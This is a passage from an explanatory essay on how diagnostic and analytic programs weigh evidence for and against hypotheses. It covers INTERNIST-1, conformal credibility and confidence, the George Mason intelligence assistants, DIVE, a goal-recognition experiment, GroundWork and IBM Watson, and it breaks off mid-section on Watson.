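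Suppose a patient has three findings, F1, F2 and F3, with imports of 3, 1 and 2. Disease A explains F1 (evoking strength 3) and F2 (strength 2), but the patient lacks a finding with a frequency of 4 in A. Disease B explains F2 (strength 3) and F3 (strength 1), but the patient lacks a finding with a frequency of 2 in B. Disease C explains only F2 (strength 1).

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
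|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| F2 | +10 | +20 | +4 |
| F3 | −6 | +4 | −6 |
| Expected finding that is absent | −15 | −4 | 0 |
| Score | 9 | 10 | −12 |

The table resembles Heuer's matrix with numbers in place of the pluses and minuses, but the program ranks diseases differently. Each disease has two minuses, so Heuer's rule of thumb could not separate them. If the program added up only the negative points, C (−16) would rank above A (−21). C comes last more because it explains so little than because of the evidence against it.

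### Competitors and diseases that may coexist

Heuer's method looks for one answer, but a patient can have more than one disease. INTERNIST-1 therefore treats two diseases as competitors only if together they explain no more of the patient's findings than one of them does alone. If they explain more together, the patient might have both.

Disease A explains findings F1 and F2, B explains F2 and F3, and C explains only F2. B and C compete because C explains nothing that B doesn't already explain. A and B may coexist because each explains a finding the other doesn't, and together they explain all three.

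The program therefore compares the leader, B, with C, which is 22 points behind, and sets A aside, although A is only one point behind. Suppose a laboratory test then finds something that only B causes. B gains 80 points, its lead over C exceeds 100, and the program concludes that the patient has B. It removes the findings that B explains, F2 and F3, and starts again with F1. Disease A now scores 20 − 15 = 5. If no other disease explains F1, A has no competitor, and the program immediately concludes that the patient also has A.

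The order in which the program confirms diagnoses can change the result. If an expert had given the finding missing for B a frequency of 3 ("about half") instead of 2 ("a sizeable minority"), B would score 7 and A would lead with 9. If a similar test then confirmed A, the program would remove F1 and F2, leaving F3, which has an import of 2. INTERNIST-1 stops when every remaining finding has an import of 2 or less, so it would never return to B, and the patient would receive one diagnosis instead of two.

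### How the program sets diagnoses aside and concludes them

INTERNIST-1 temporarily drops any disease that scores too far below the leading one, and reconsiders it if later evidence raises its relative score. It diagnoses the leading disease if no competitor remains or if the nearest one is at least 90 points behind. Until then it asks questions. If five or more diseases are within 45 points of the top, it asks about findings that are frequent in them, since negative answers would count against them. If two to four are that close, it looks for questions that will separate their scores. If the nearest competitor is 46 to 89 points behind, it asks about findings that would strongly support the leading disease.

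Pople (1982), in *Internist-I transcript*, annotates a session about an alcoholic man with fever, jaundice and muscle pain who had been around rabbits or other small mammals. The program first displayed five liver diseases, including a form of cirrhosis. After the doctor answered no to two questions, about intermittent jaundice and weight loss, the cirrhosis disappeared from the display. Pople points out that the score for cirrhosis had dropped below the threshold but the program had not ruled the disease out. The program printed nothing to tell the doctor this.

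The doctor then answered no to four questions about abdominal pain. By the published profile, three of those answers would lower the score for alcoholic hepatitis by 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 points, and the fourth is not in the profile. All the liver diseases lost points, and leptospirosis, a bacterial infection that people catch from animals, moved into first place. The new display listed the findings that leptospirosis explained, such as the contact with small mammals, and those it did not, such as the jaundice, but it did not mention abdominal pain. The absence of pain had caused the switch, yet a doctor reading the display might reasonably have thought the cause was the contact with animals, which had been in the program's data from the start.

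The program recorded both kinds of contrary evidence but showed only one, and only for the leading diagnosis. It printed no scores, and its list of unexplained findings was incomplete. In Miller and colleagues' sample case, the user entered 50 positive findings. The first display lists 24 as explained and 15 as unexplained. The other 11 appear nowhere, perhaps because their import was low.

A positive blood test confirmed the first diagnosis, leptospirosis. The program then turned to the remaining findings and produced a new list, with cirrhosis back at the top and leptospirosis of the liver, which had not appeared before, next to it. When the program concludes that a patient has one disease, it gives a bonus to others that the disease can cause or lead to, equal to 20 points times the frequency of the link. For example, a diagnosis of alcoholic hepatitis gives a bonus of 40 to hepatic encephalopathy,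 a brain disturbance due to liver failure. The program eventually chose leptospirosis of the liver. It asked at least another twenty questions about the patient's kidney trouble but reached no conclusion.

The word "CONCLUDE" can also mean different things. The program prints it when the leading diagnosis is 90 points ahead or has no competitors. It also prints it when a diagnosis falls short of the required lead but no useful questions remain, because the team programmed it to relax the standard in that situation. In the sample case, it concluded hepatic encephalopathy this way after the doctor could not supply a test result. An analyst under Directive 203 would have to tell the reader about such a difference in the basis for a judgment. INTERNIST-1 also could not withdraw a conclusion when contradictory evidence arrived later.

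### The test on 19 hospital cases

Miller and colleagues tested the program on Massachusetts General Hospital cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1969. Journals choose such cases because they are hard, and researchers still use them to test newer systems. The team compared INTERNIST-1 with the hospital's own clinicians and with the case discussants, experts who work through the published findings before learning the pathologists' answer. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as "definitive" if the program or doctor stated it outright, and as "tentative" if it headed an unresolved list.

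| | INTERNIST-1 | Clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, close to the clinicians' 28 but well behind the discussants' 35. It was more cautious than either group, and 17 of its 22 definitive diagnoses were right (77%), compared with 74% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants. With so few cases, those percentages are practically equal, but they suggest that the 90-point rule did not make the program declare definitive diagnoses too readily.

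The selection of cases helped the program. The team reviewed 42 and kept only the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the program's knowledge base, which covered an estimated 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. They excluded the other 23 because a program can't find a disease it has no profile for. The test therefore provides no evidence about what INTERNIST-1 would do when a correct diagnosis is missing from its knowledge base.

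The team concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use and listed among its deficiencies that it could not explain its "thinking". They also called the way it explained patients' findings shallow. Once the program concluded that a patient had a disease, it attributed every finding on that disease's profile to the disease, including findings the disease had not caused. In one case it attributed a patient's low blood potassium to hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help bring on hepatic encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause, but the profile did not distinguish the disease's causes from its effects. Such misattributions occurred six times and were the program's greatest failing in the test. A doctor who relied on the program's list of explained findings could have left the real cause untreated.

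Like MYCIN's certainty factors, the scores wrongly counted related findings as separate evidence. Jaundice, dark urine and bilirubin in the urine can all result from the same excess of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, yet together they add 4 + 4 + 10 = 18 points to alcoholic hepatitis. This was found to favour the most common explanation too strongly. Part of the reason may be that evoking strength already reflects how common a disease is, so a common disease gets extra points for being common each time it explains another finding.

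### What a fit score leaves out

INTERNIST-1's total score ranks diseases by fit but doesn't establish that the best one fits well. The program concludes a diagnosis based only on its lead over the nearest competitor. Suppose one patient's top two diseases score 150 and 55, and another's score −20 and −115. Both leaders are 95 points ahead, so the program concludes both, even though the evidence against the second patient's diagnosis outweighs the evidence for it. This could easily happen when the patient's true disease has no profile.

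A minimum score wouldn't solve the problem, because the score is a sum. A diagnosis can score far more points for a patient with 50 recorded findings than for one with ten, and some profiles are much longer than others. To judge whether 60 points is a good fit, a doctor would need to know what scores patients with known diagnoses usually get.

### Credibility and confidence

Conformal prediction makes that comparison. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their colleagues developed it in the 1990s as an addition to existing prediction programs. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) describes a version that reports two numbers with each answer.

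Suppose a hospital has records of 99 patients with known diagnoses and is diagnosing a new patient. The program temporarily assumes that the new patient has one candidate disease, then calculates how strange each of the 100 patients is for their diagnosis. It could treat patients with lower fit scores as stranger. The disease's p-value is the proportion of the 100 patients, including the new one, who are at least as strange as the new patient. If 59 of the earlier patients are at least as strange, the p-value is 60/100, or .60, and if none are, it is .01. The program repeats this for each disease and predicts the one with the largest p-value.

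Credibility is the largest p-value. Confidence is one minus the second largest. Here are two patients:

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C | Credibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | .60 | .04 | .01 | .60 | .96 |
| Second patient | .03 | .01 | .01 | .03 | .99 |

The program diagnoses disease A in both patients. The evidence against B and C is strong for the first patient and even stronger for the second, so the program reports higher confidence in the second diagnosis. But for the second patient, the evidence against A is nearly as strong. Only two of the 99 earlier patients were as strange as this one would be with disease A. None of the listed diseases fits this patient, yet a doctor who saw only the confidence figure would trust the worse diagnosis more. Any method that works by elimination, including ACH, carries the same risk, because strong evidence against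 the alternatives supports the remaining hypothesis only if the correct one is on the list.

Neither number is a likelihood. A credibility of .60 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the patient has disease A, and the p-values for different diseases need not add up to 1. "Confidence" here also doesn't mean an analyst's rating of her sources and logic. Credibility is somewhat closer to such a rating, because a low value is a sign that the program's past cases may be a poor basis for judging this one.

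Gammerman and Vovk give an example with handwritten digits. A program trained on 7,291 images read a new image of a 6 as a 4, with a confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. Six other digits had larger p-values than the right answer, so the ranking was of little use, but the low credibility was a clear warning. They advise trusting a prediction only if confidence is close to 100% and credibility is at least about 5%.

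A program can also use p-values to report on the alternatives it rejects. For one patient with acute abdominal pain, dyspepsia (indigestion) had a p-value of 80.56%, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) 5.72% and appendicitis 1.23%, with six other diagnoses at 2.83% or less. A doctor who wants 90% certainty of including the right answer can keep only dyspepsia. At 95% she must also keep cholecystitis, and at 99% she must keep five diagnoses, including appendicitis. She can see from the p-values how firmly the program rejects each alternative, but not which symptoms count against it.

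These lists are called prediction sets. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, explain that a 95% set will contain the truth at least 95% of the time if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the old and new cases could equally well have come in any other order. This mathematical guarantee holds whatever measure of strangeness the program uses, but a poor measure makes the sets larger. A set can contain the truth and still be unhelpful. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical images with the classes that several experts had chosen, and found that checking only for the true class overestimated performance, because this check ignores any unlikely classes in the set.

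A set with several answers and a set with none are both reasons to hesitate. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, call the first case ambiguity rejection, because the program can't tell the candidates apart, and the second novelty rejection, because no candidate is a good enough match. They also warn against applying the guarantee to the single-answer sets alone. Suppose a program chooses between two diseases for 1,000 patients at the 95% level, and 50 of its sets are wrong. Suppose also that 400 sets contain both diseases, so they are all correct, and ten are empty, so they are all wrong. The other 40 errors are then among the 590 single-answer sets, which have an error rate of 6.8% rather than 5%.

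Two answers may also mean that the patient has two diseases. *Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy* tested a method for separating normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, from other conditions. The method assigned six patients to both groups. Four of them had a brain biopsy, and three of the biopsies showed Alzheimer's disease, which supports the idea that these patients had both diseases. Four biopsies are very few, but the result recalls INTERNIST-1's distinction between competing and coexisting diseases. Even if both diagnoses are right, conformal confidence is low for such a patient because the second-highest p-value is high.

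### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

Many modern classifiers divide a total probability of 1 among the classes they know, which can hide a poor fit much as the top diagnosis's lead did in INTERNIST-1. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, explain that when a classifier gives some classes almost no probability for an unfamiliar input, the probabilities of the other classes must rise, even if the input resembles none of them. Researchers have therefore begun to use credibility to flag such inputs.

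An early example is Transcend (2017), a tool for detecting unfamiliar kinds of malicious software. According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), it calculates a separate p-value for each class instead of using the classifier's own confidence. Biologists have used conformal p-values to find cells whose type was missing from the training data, as in *Conformal inference for reliable single cell RNA-seq annotation*. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats an empty set as a sign that an input is too unusual for any of its classes.

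Wang and colleagues built Prom, a tool for programs that analyse computer code. To show why it was needed, they reported that a bug detector trained on code from 2012 to 2014 scored above 0.8 out of 1 on code from the same period, but below 0.3 on later code. Prom calculates credibility and confidence in several ways and takes a majority vote on whether to accept each prediction. Across 13 models and five tasks, it caught an average of 96% of the wrong predictions while flagging fewer than 14% of the right ones.

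The result is strong, but the alarm's usefulness depends on how often the model is wrong. If a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 predictions, Prom would catch about 96 of them but might also flag up to 126 correct answers, so more than half of its warnings could be false. If a model failed as often as the old bug detector did on new code, most warnings would be justified.

Gammerman and Vovk note that if new cases come from the same source as the old ones, at most 5% will have a credibility of 5% or less. This limits false alarms, but no similar limit applies to the number of unfamiliar cases that receive high credibility. That number depends on how strangeness is measured, and a classifier's own confidence can be a poor measure.

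In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort the spectra of exploding and flaring astronomical objects into seven classes, then gave it 289 spectra from 11 kinds of object left out of its training. These included 11 blazars, which are galaxies with a bright jet pointing towards Earth. The classifier labelled ten of them, with an average confidence of 79%, as cataclysmic variables, which are pairs of stars in which one pulls gas from the other.

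For one blazar the figure was 92.7%, and all six versions of the classifier agreed. The 95% prediction set contained only the wrong class. The classifier's confidence did not distinguish the blazar from ordinary cases. A separate detector, which combined 16 measures of how unusual the spectrum looked inside the network, gave a p-value of .046, just low enough to flag it. The combined detector also flagged 54 of 67 novae, stellar outbursts that were also absent from the training data, but only four of ten calcium-rich explosions, which closely resemble ordinary supernovae.

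## Agents that set out the evidence for and against each hypothesis

Some agents' main output is the evidence for and against each hypothesis. Gheorghe Tecuci, David Schum, Dorin Marcu, Mihai Boicu and their colleagues at George Mason University built a series of such assistants for intelligence analysts, including Disciple-LTA, TIACRITIS and Cogent. The analyst thinks of hypotheses and judges the evidence, while the program lays out the argument and calculates how likely each hypothesis is.

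### The missing caesium

*Computational Theory and Cognitive Assistant for Intelligence Analysis* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates TIACRITIS on an invented case. An analyst called Mavis reads in a newspaper that a canister of radioactive caesium-137 is missing from a company's warehouse in Maryland. She suspects that terrorists will set off a dirty bomb in Washington. For her to be right, the canister must really be missing, someone must have stolen it, the thief must have links to a terrorist organisation, and the organisation must plan to build a bomb and use it in Washington. Every step has alternatives. The newspaper could be wrong, an employee could have misplaced the canister or taken it for a project, and a thief could work for a competitor.

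Mavis and the program test each step before going on to the next. They split the hypothesis that the canister is missing into three that are narrow enough to test: it was in the warehouse, it is no longer there, and nobody checked it out. Ralph, the warehouse supervisor, tells Mavis that the canister is on the register but not in its locker, that nobody checked it out, and that someone appears to have forced the lock. The program concludes that the canister is very likely missing.

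For the next step, Mavis finds security footage of a person loading a container into a rental truck. The guard's records also show a truck on the site the day before the company noticed the loss. The program rates theft by truck as very likely. It rates use of the canister in a project as very unlikely, because a vice president says none of the company's projects involves caesium-137. Mavis finds no evidence either way on whether someone misplaced the canister.

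Heuer would call the misplacement hypothesis unproven, not disproved. A reader of the full argument can see this because no evidence appears under the hypothesis, but the label alone may not show it. In MASH, a later program from the same team, "lacking support" covers every probability from 0 to 50%, so a hypothesis that strong evidence contradicts can get the same label as one that nobody has investigated. Directive 203 divides the same 0–50% range into four bands.

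### How the program weighs an item of evidence

The analyst rates each item of evidence for credibility, the probability that the item is true, and relevance, the probability that the hypothesis is true if the item is true. The program takes the lower rating as the item's force, because evidence has to be both believable and relevant to be convincing. For example, Mavis rates Ralph's statement about the register as certain in relevance and almost certain in credibility, so its force is "almost certain".

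If several items favour a hypothesis, the program uses the force of the strongest. It does the same for the items against the hypothesis, then balances the two results. In *Instructing a Cognitive Agent to Perform Sensemaking in Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues give an example in which the favouring evidence has a force of "almost certain" and the disfavouring evidence "barely likely" (50–55%). The balance is "very likely", so the disfavouring evidence lowers the hypothesis's rating by one level.

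The program then works upwards. A hypothesis that needs all of its sub-hypotheses to be true gets the rating of the weakest one, and a hypothesis that needs only one of them to be true gets the rating of the strongest. In TIACRITIS, the analyst can choose an average or a weighted sum instead.

Analysts can also break credibility into parts, and *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019) uses competence, veracity and accuracy for a witness. Evidence of all three can make a report certain, but competence and veracity without accuracy can make it only likely, and veracity alone barely likely, since an honest witness may have been standing too far away. Veracity depends on factors such as the source's past reports, whether other evidence agrees, and whether the report serves the source's own goals. Directive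 203 calls for analysts to describe much the same qualities in their sources. The program also has a category for missing evidence, which is evidence that should exist but that nobody has found, such as the factory's announcement of a breakdown.

The team chose these rules over Bayes' theorem partly because the rules are simple and partly because the team doubts that any single theory of probability suits intelligence work, where evidence can be incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory at once. The team argues that a Bayesian calculation measures how strong the existing evidence is but not how many relevant questions remain unanswered.

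Taking the strongest item has a real advantage over MYCIN's method of adding support. Three reports from one source, each rated "likely", still give "likely", whereas MYCIN would have counted each in full. But three witnesses who have never met also give only "likely", although their agreement should count for more. (An analyst can allow for this by raising their credibility.)

The rule for combining sub-hypotheses is more worrying because it could make a long argument, like the one from a newspaper story to a bomb in Washington, look much stronger than it is. The probability that several sub-hypotheses are all true can't be higher than that of the least probable one, and it is often far lower. If three independent sub-hypotheses each have a 60% chance, the chance that all three are true is about 22% (.6 × .6 × .6), but the program would still report "likely".

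In their 2019 paper, Tecuci and colleagues also say that an analyst should assess both a probability (likelihood) and her confidence in it (analytic confidence). In their paper on MASH, they suggest assessing that confidence by changing an assumption slightly and seeing how far the main judgment moves. If it moves a lot, her confidence should be low. This test is more specific than anything in Directive 203, and the program can do the recalculation at once.

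### What Cogent reports, and to whom

Cogent can produce a structured report of the whole argument, including the assumptions that stand in for missing information. The analyst then rewrites the report for her readers. The program can also warn her of some biases, such as looking only for evidence that supports her favourite hypothesis or settling on the first one that seems good enough.

The argument accurately reflects the program's calculation, because the program computes the rating from it, but it may not reflect the analyst's thinking. She supplies the credibility and relevance ratings, and if she already believes the theft happened, she can adjust them until the program's rating matches her belief. Heuer's matrix has the same problem, but with the program a reviewer can at least see each rating and dispute it.

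Evidence that analysts do better work with these programs is scarce. The team used a version called sInvestigator in three undergraduate science courses and found it particularly helpful when students had to judge the credibility of evidence from the internet. However, the 2019 paper gives no comparison with students who worked without it. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes a version that added the judgments of a crowd to try to make analyses better and easier to understand. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US research funding agency, supported it through a programme called CREATE, which ended in February 2020. IARPA's summary of CREATE gives no results for Co-Arg and uses a different platform, from the University of Melbourne, as its example of success.

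### DIVE and the withdrawal of a source

Cogent's argument links evidence to a hypothesis. When several programs process the evidence first, a reader may also want to know where each item came from and what each program did to it. *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (Friedman, Rye and colleagues, 2020) describes DIVE (Dynamic Information Validation and Explanation), a system built to store that history as a provenance graph.

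The graph uses an existing standard called PROV, which has three kinds of element: entities are pieces of information, such as a document or a conclusion; activities are the operations that produce them; and agents are the people or programs responsible. DIVE lets agents add judgments about these elements. An agent can rate the likelihood of a statement and its own confidence on the scales in Directive 203, record that one entity counts for or against another, prefer one inference to another, or mark a group of statements as consistent or in conflict.

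In the demonstration, which is also invented, the programs conclude that a cargo ship called Lady Ada was in the United States at some point. They reach this conclusion by three routes. The first uses the position that the ship's transponder broadcasts. The second starts from an article by a fictitious news service, and the third from a Twitter post. From each text, one program picks out the names "Lady Ada" and "USA", and another infers from the wording that the ship was there.

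For each element of the graph, DIVE works out every combination of sources and operations that is enough to produce it. A conclusion falls only if the user has withdrawn something from every combination. She can therefore test the conclusion by switching sources or operations off:

| Withdrawn | Transponder route | News route | Twitter route | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ship's reports about itself | falls | stands | stands | stands |
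| Name recognition | stands | falls | falls | stands |
| Both | falls | falls | falls | falls |

The conclusion has two independent supports, not the three it appears to have, because a fault in the name-recognition program could undermine both the article and the post. A list of sources would not show this weakness.

Confidence passes along the same links. In the demonstration, a human analyst gives the news article a confidence of only 0.1. The news service itself has a fairly high rating, but from that point on the low rating of the article dominates its route. Where routes meet, the user chooses whether DIVE should take the minimum, the maximum or the average. Suppose the three routes arrive with ratings of .9, .1 and .5:

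| Rule | With the article | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | .1 | .5 |
| Average | .5 | .7 |
| Maximum | .9 | .9 |

Under the first two rules, the conclusion becomes more credible when the user removes a document that supports it. That makes little sense, because a doubtful article that agrees with better sources shouldn't make the conclusion less credible. None of the three rules raises credibility when sources agree. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a Bayesian method could replace the rules.

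DIVE runs a test similar to the repair-van test in the factory example, but it uses the graph and doesn't run the programs again. Friedman and colleagues assume that every program logs its sources and operations correctly, completely and in the right amount of detail, and they warn that the results could otherwise mislead. If the news service had copied its story from Twitter and nobody had recorded that, the graph would show two sources instead of one. DIVE also treats each operation as a single step, so a user can see that the name-recognition program contributed but not why it identified a word as the name of a ship.

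The demonstration includes no rival hypothesis about where the ship was. A user can learn how the programs reached their conclusion and what it depends on, but not why they rejected any alternatives. Friedman and colleagues had not yet tested DIVE with users and called doing so an important next step.

### Weight of evidence in goal recognition

In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) tested their agent with users. Goal recognition means inferring what someone is trying to do from what they have done so far. The agent lists the possible goals and gives the strongest evidence for and against each, without recommending one. The idea comes from evaluative AI, a proposal whose supporters think people judge better when a program helps them examine their own hypotheses than when it gives an answer and justifies it.

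The agent measures evidence by its weight. If q is the probability of a goal before the evidence and p the probability after it, the weight is

log [ p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q ]

This is the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds. By Bayes' theorem, it equals the weight of evidence that Heckerman used to translate MYCIN's certainty factors. For example, if three destinations are equally likely, q is one third and the odds of each are 1 to 2, or .5. If the evidence raises the probability of one destination to 60%, its odds triple to 1.5 and the weight is 1.10 (using natural logarithms). If the evidence lowers the probability to 20%, the odds halve to .25 and the weight is −.69.

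In the published example, a car may be heading for a supermarket, a petrol station or a park. Another program calculates the probability of each destination by comparing the car's route with the best route there. The car's first two moves fit all three destinations. The car then turns right, away from the best route to the park, and later passes the turn-off for the petrol station.

| Move | Supermarket | Petrol station | Park |
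|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | .22 | .22 | −.33 |
| 4 | .26 | .26 | −.56 |
| 5 | .51 | .09 | −.67 |
| 6 | .64 | −.11 | −.76 |

As evidence for a goal, the agent selects the move with the highest weight, which is move 6 for the supermarket. As evidence against a goal, it selects the move with the largest fall, which is move 3 for the park and move 6 for the petrol station.

The agent's method of choosing supporting evidence is flawed because it always compares the current probability with the starting one, so each figure gives the weight of the whole journey so far rather than of the latest move. A single move's contribution is its figure minus the one before. For the supermarket, the agent selects move 6, which added .13, although move 5 had added .25. For the petrol station, it selects move 4, which added .04, although the right turn at move 3 had added .22. Alshehri and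 colleagues noticed the same problem with contrary evidence, where the lowest figure for the park would always be the most recent, so they used the largest fall instead. Using the largest rise would have corrected the supporting evidence too.

### The experiment with 275 people

The participants, whom the team recruited online, watched for illegal fishing. Each saw six pictures of a ship's track towards one of three ports. They estimated which port it was heading for and decided whether to send the coast guard. The program was right in half of the cases. Alshehri and colleagues assigned the participants at random to one of three displays:

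- the program's probabilities for each goal, with an explanation (89 people)
- only the goal it predicted, with the same kind of explanation (96 people)
- the evidence for and against each goal, with no prediction (90 people)

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises people most when they are confident and wrong. The counts below show the number of scenarios, out of six, in which the group with evidence for and against did significantly better or worse than each of the other groups.

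| Compared with | Task | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Destination | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Probabilities | Coast guard | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Prediction only | Destination | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Prediction only | Coast guard | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Alshehri and colleagues conclude that their design improves decisions in complex scenarios. The destination task gives this some support. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis did better than those who saw only a prediction in three scenarios, all of which the researchers had designed to be hard. But they did worse in the fourth hard scenario, and they did better than people who saw probabilities in only one of the four. The results of the coast guard task follow no clear pattern. People who saw probabilities were also the slowest, taking about 15% longer than those who saw evidence for and against.

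In the destination task, people who saw the evidence without a prediction were less likely to make a mistake when the program was wrong, but more likely to make one when it was right. The simplest explanation is that they followed the program less, not that they were better at telling when to follow it. Because this group saw contrary evidence and also received no prediction, the experiment can't show whether the contrary evidence made the difference. A fourth group, given both a prediction and the evidence for and against it, would have helped to separate the two effects.

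People found the balanced display less predictable than either of the others, and rated the explanations that came with a single prediction as more satisfying and more detailed. Heuer had reported that analysts feared discussing alternatives would weaken their case. Judging by these ratings, readers may also prefer a one-sided account, even when it is not more useful to them.

### Hand-built structure and supplied numbers

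All three designs depend on work done beforehand. Analysts had to break the caesium case into sub-hypotheses and rate every item. DIVE needs agents to rate their sources. The goal-recognition agent takes its probabilities from another program, which considers only the goals on a list it is given and assumes that the right one is among them. Much of the reasoning arguably took place before the program started, and precise ratings may rest on guesses. *Argument Mapping in Intelligence Analysis* makes a related objection to argument diagrams in general. Putting numbers on some of the boxes can be reasonable, but putting them on every box may mislead, depending on what the boxes contain.

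Because experts are hard to find, Boicu, Tecuci and Marcu (2012) proposed in *Rapid Argumentation Capture from Analysis Reports* taking arguments from reports that experts had already written. They used a report on the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo to build an assistant that assesses whether a terrorist organisation is pursuing weapons of mass destruction.

The team tried to have MASH learn from a single worked example, in which an analyst showed it how to judge whether an imaginary country, Bogustan, was making chemical weapons. The example contained 44 hypotheses and 29 items of evidence. One of its arguments was that Bogustan had a security motive because it felt threatened by an enemy, Halifaza. The analyst pointed to the fact that justified this step, that Bogustan has Halifaza as an enemy, and MASH turned it into a rule by replacing the names with general categories.

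MASH learned 24 rules this way and applied them to a second imaginary country, Shamland, which might have been enriching uranium. It applied 20 correctly and four incorrectly, including the rule about enemies, which left out Shamland's additional motive of dominating its neighbour. The analyst added an exception and taught MASH a new rule for such cases. The result is promising, but the same team wrote both cases, which closely resemble each other. The analyst also had to recognise that an argument was incomplete, which is harder than recognising that it is wrong. Tecuci and colleagues expect the time saved on later analyses to far outweigh the effort of training.

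### GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract arguments from documents and arrange them according to a six-part scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the factory report, for example, the claim is that a cash shortage is unlikely, and the grounds are that steel still arrives. The warrant, which connects the two, is that suppliers stop delivering to customers who can't pay. Backing supports the warrant, perhaps with a study of how suppliers behave. A qualifier limits the claim, for instance to this month. A rebuttal describes when the claim would fail, such as if the factory paid for its steel long ago.

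GroundWork keeps what the model extracted in a fixed graph and gives the analyst a second graph to edit. The model can suggest additions to this one, but only the analyst can accept them. The analyst can also compare claims in a matrix based on analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The model marks each item of evidence as supporting, attacking or neutral towards each claim, and the items that best distinguish the claims come first. If the analyst overrules a mark or sets an item aside, the model reconsiders its judgment. Neither the analyst nor the model has to give probabilities, which removes one source of false precision.

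Vink and colleagues illustrate GroundWork with an analyst who asks whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. She has five public reports, including two by the Government Accountability Office and one by the RAND Corporation. She enters two opposing judgments, that it can and that it cannot, and has GroundWork compare them.

The analyst's main finding was that the evidence did not distinguish between the two judgments. The reports agreed that the country makes few magnets, relies on China and has little capacity to refine the raw materials. Those facts establish that there is a shortage, which both judgments assume, but not how long it will last. The reports also described opportunities to build new plants, but did not establish that anyone could build them and bring them up to full production in time. The analyst named the growth of processing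 and magnet production as the indicator to watch, and noted that stockpiling would help only for a short time.

This inconclusive result is a better answer than a forced choice. Evidence that fits both judgments equally well has a weight of zero, so it should leave an analyst's probability unchanged. That probability need not be 50%, since she may have other good reasons to doubt that new industries can grow so fast. But the finding depends on the model having extracted the right passages and marked them correctly. If it had missed a construction schedule in one of the reports, the matrix would look just as inconclusive.

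A medical example shows why a count of supporting items can mislead. A researcher asks whether adding a redesigned cancer drug to an existing immunotherapy helps patients. GroundWork finds 16 items in favour, 12 of them from studies in mice, and four against. The only clinical trial among the documents found that tumours responded in 27.7% of patients who received the added drug and 36.0% of those who did not. The argument for the drug assumes that results in mice carry over to people, but none of the papers states this warrant. GroundWork marks it as inferred, so the researcher can see that the argument depends on it and limit her claim to mice.

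Vink and colleagues wrote these scenarios to demonstrate the system, so they show what a careful user could do with it rather than typical use. The team also showed GroundWork to four professionals from their own networks (a data analyst at a consultancy, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist) in sessions of about an hour. All four recognised the kinds of argument it displays. But the lawyer gives a Supreme Court ruling more weight than any number of lower ones, and the immunologist discounts papers that have not passed peer review. Marking evidence as "supporting" or "attacking" doesn't capture either judgment. Vink and colleagues therefore warn that an explicit argument is not necessarily correct.

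The data analyst had a different reservation. This participant came to understand the documents by sorting through them by hand, and giving that work to a model meant losing some control. An analyst given a finished graph may check every link and still be slow to notice a missing hypothesis or document.

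## Confidence tested against results in IBM Watson and in language models

GroundWork gives no probabilities, and most of the earlier agents depended on numbers that experts or analysts had chosen. IBM's Watson learned its numbers from thousands of old quiz questions with known answers. IBM built it to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz in which a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns. Contestants may stay silent when unsure, so Watson needed a good estimate of its chance of being right. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's most successful champions.

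### How Watson calculated its confidence

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, describe the program's steps. For a clue such as "Chile shares its longest land border with this country", they are roughly as follows:

1. Watson works out what kind of answer the clue asks for, here a country.
2. It searches a stored library of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and collects several hundred candidate answers.
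3. A few quick tests reduce these to about 100.
4. For each remaining candidate, it searches again with the candidate's name added to the words of the clue, looking for passages that might support it.
5. More than 50 small programs, called scorers, rate the evidence for each candidate.
6. A separately trained model turns the ratings into a probability that the candidate is right.

Watson's scorers measure different things. For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on September 8, 1974, Watson found a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, because both names are in the passage. Another scorer compares the grammar of the clue and the passage, and it rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Scorers can also provide evidence against an answer. For a clue about who became a tax collector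 in Andalusia in 1594, one scorer ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

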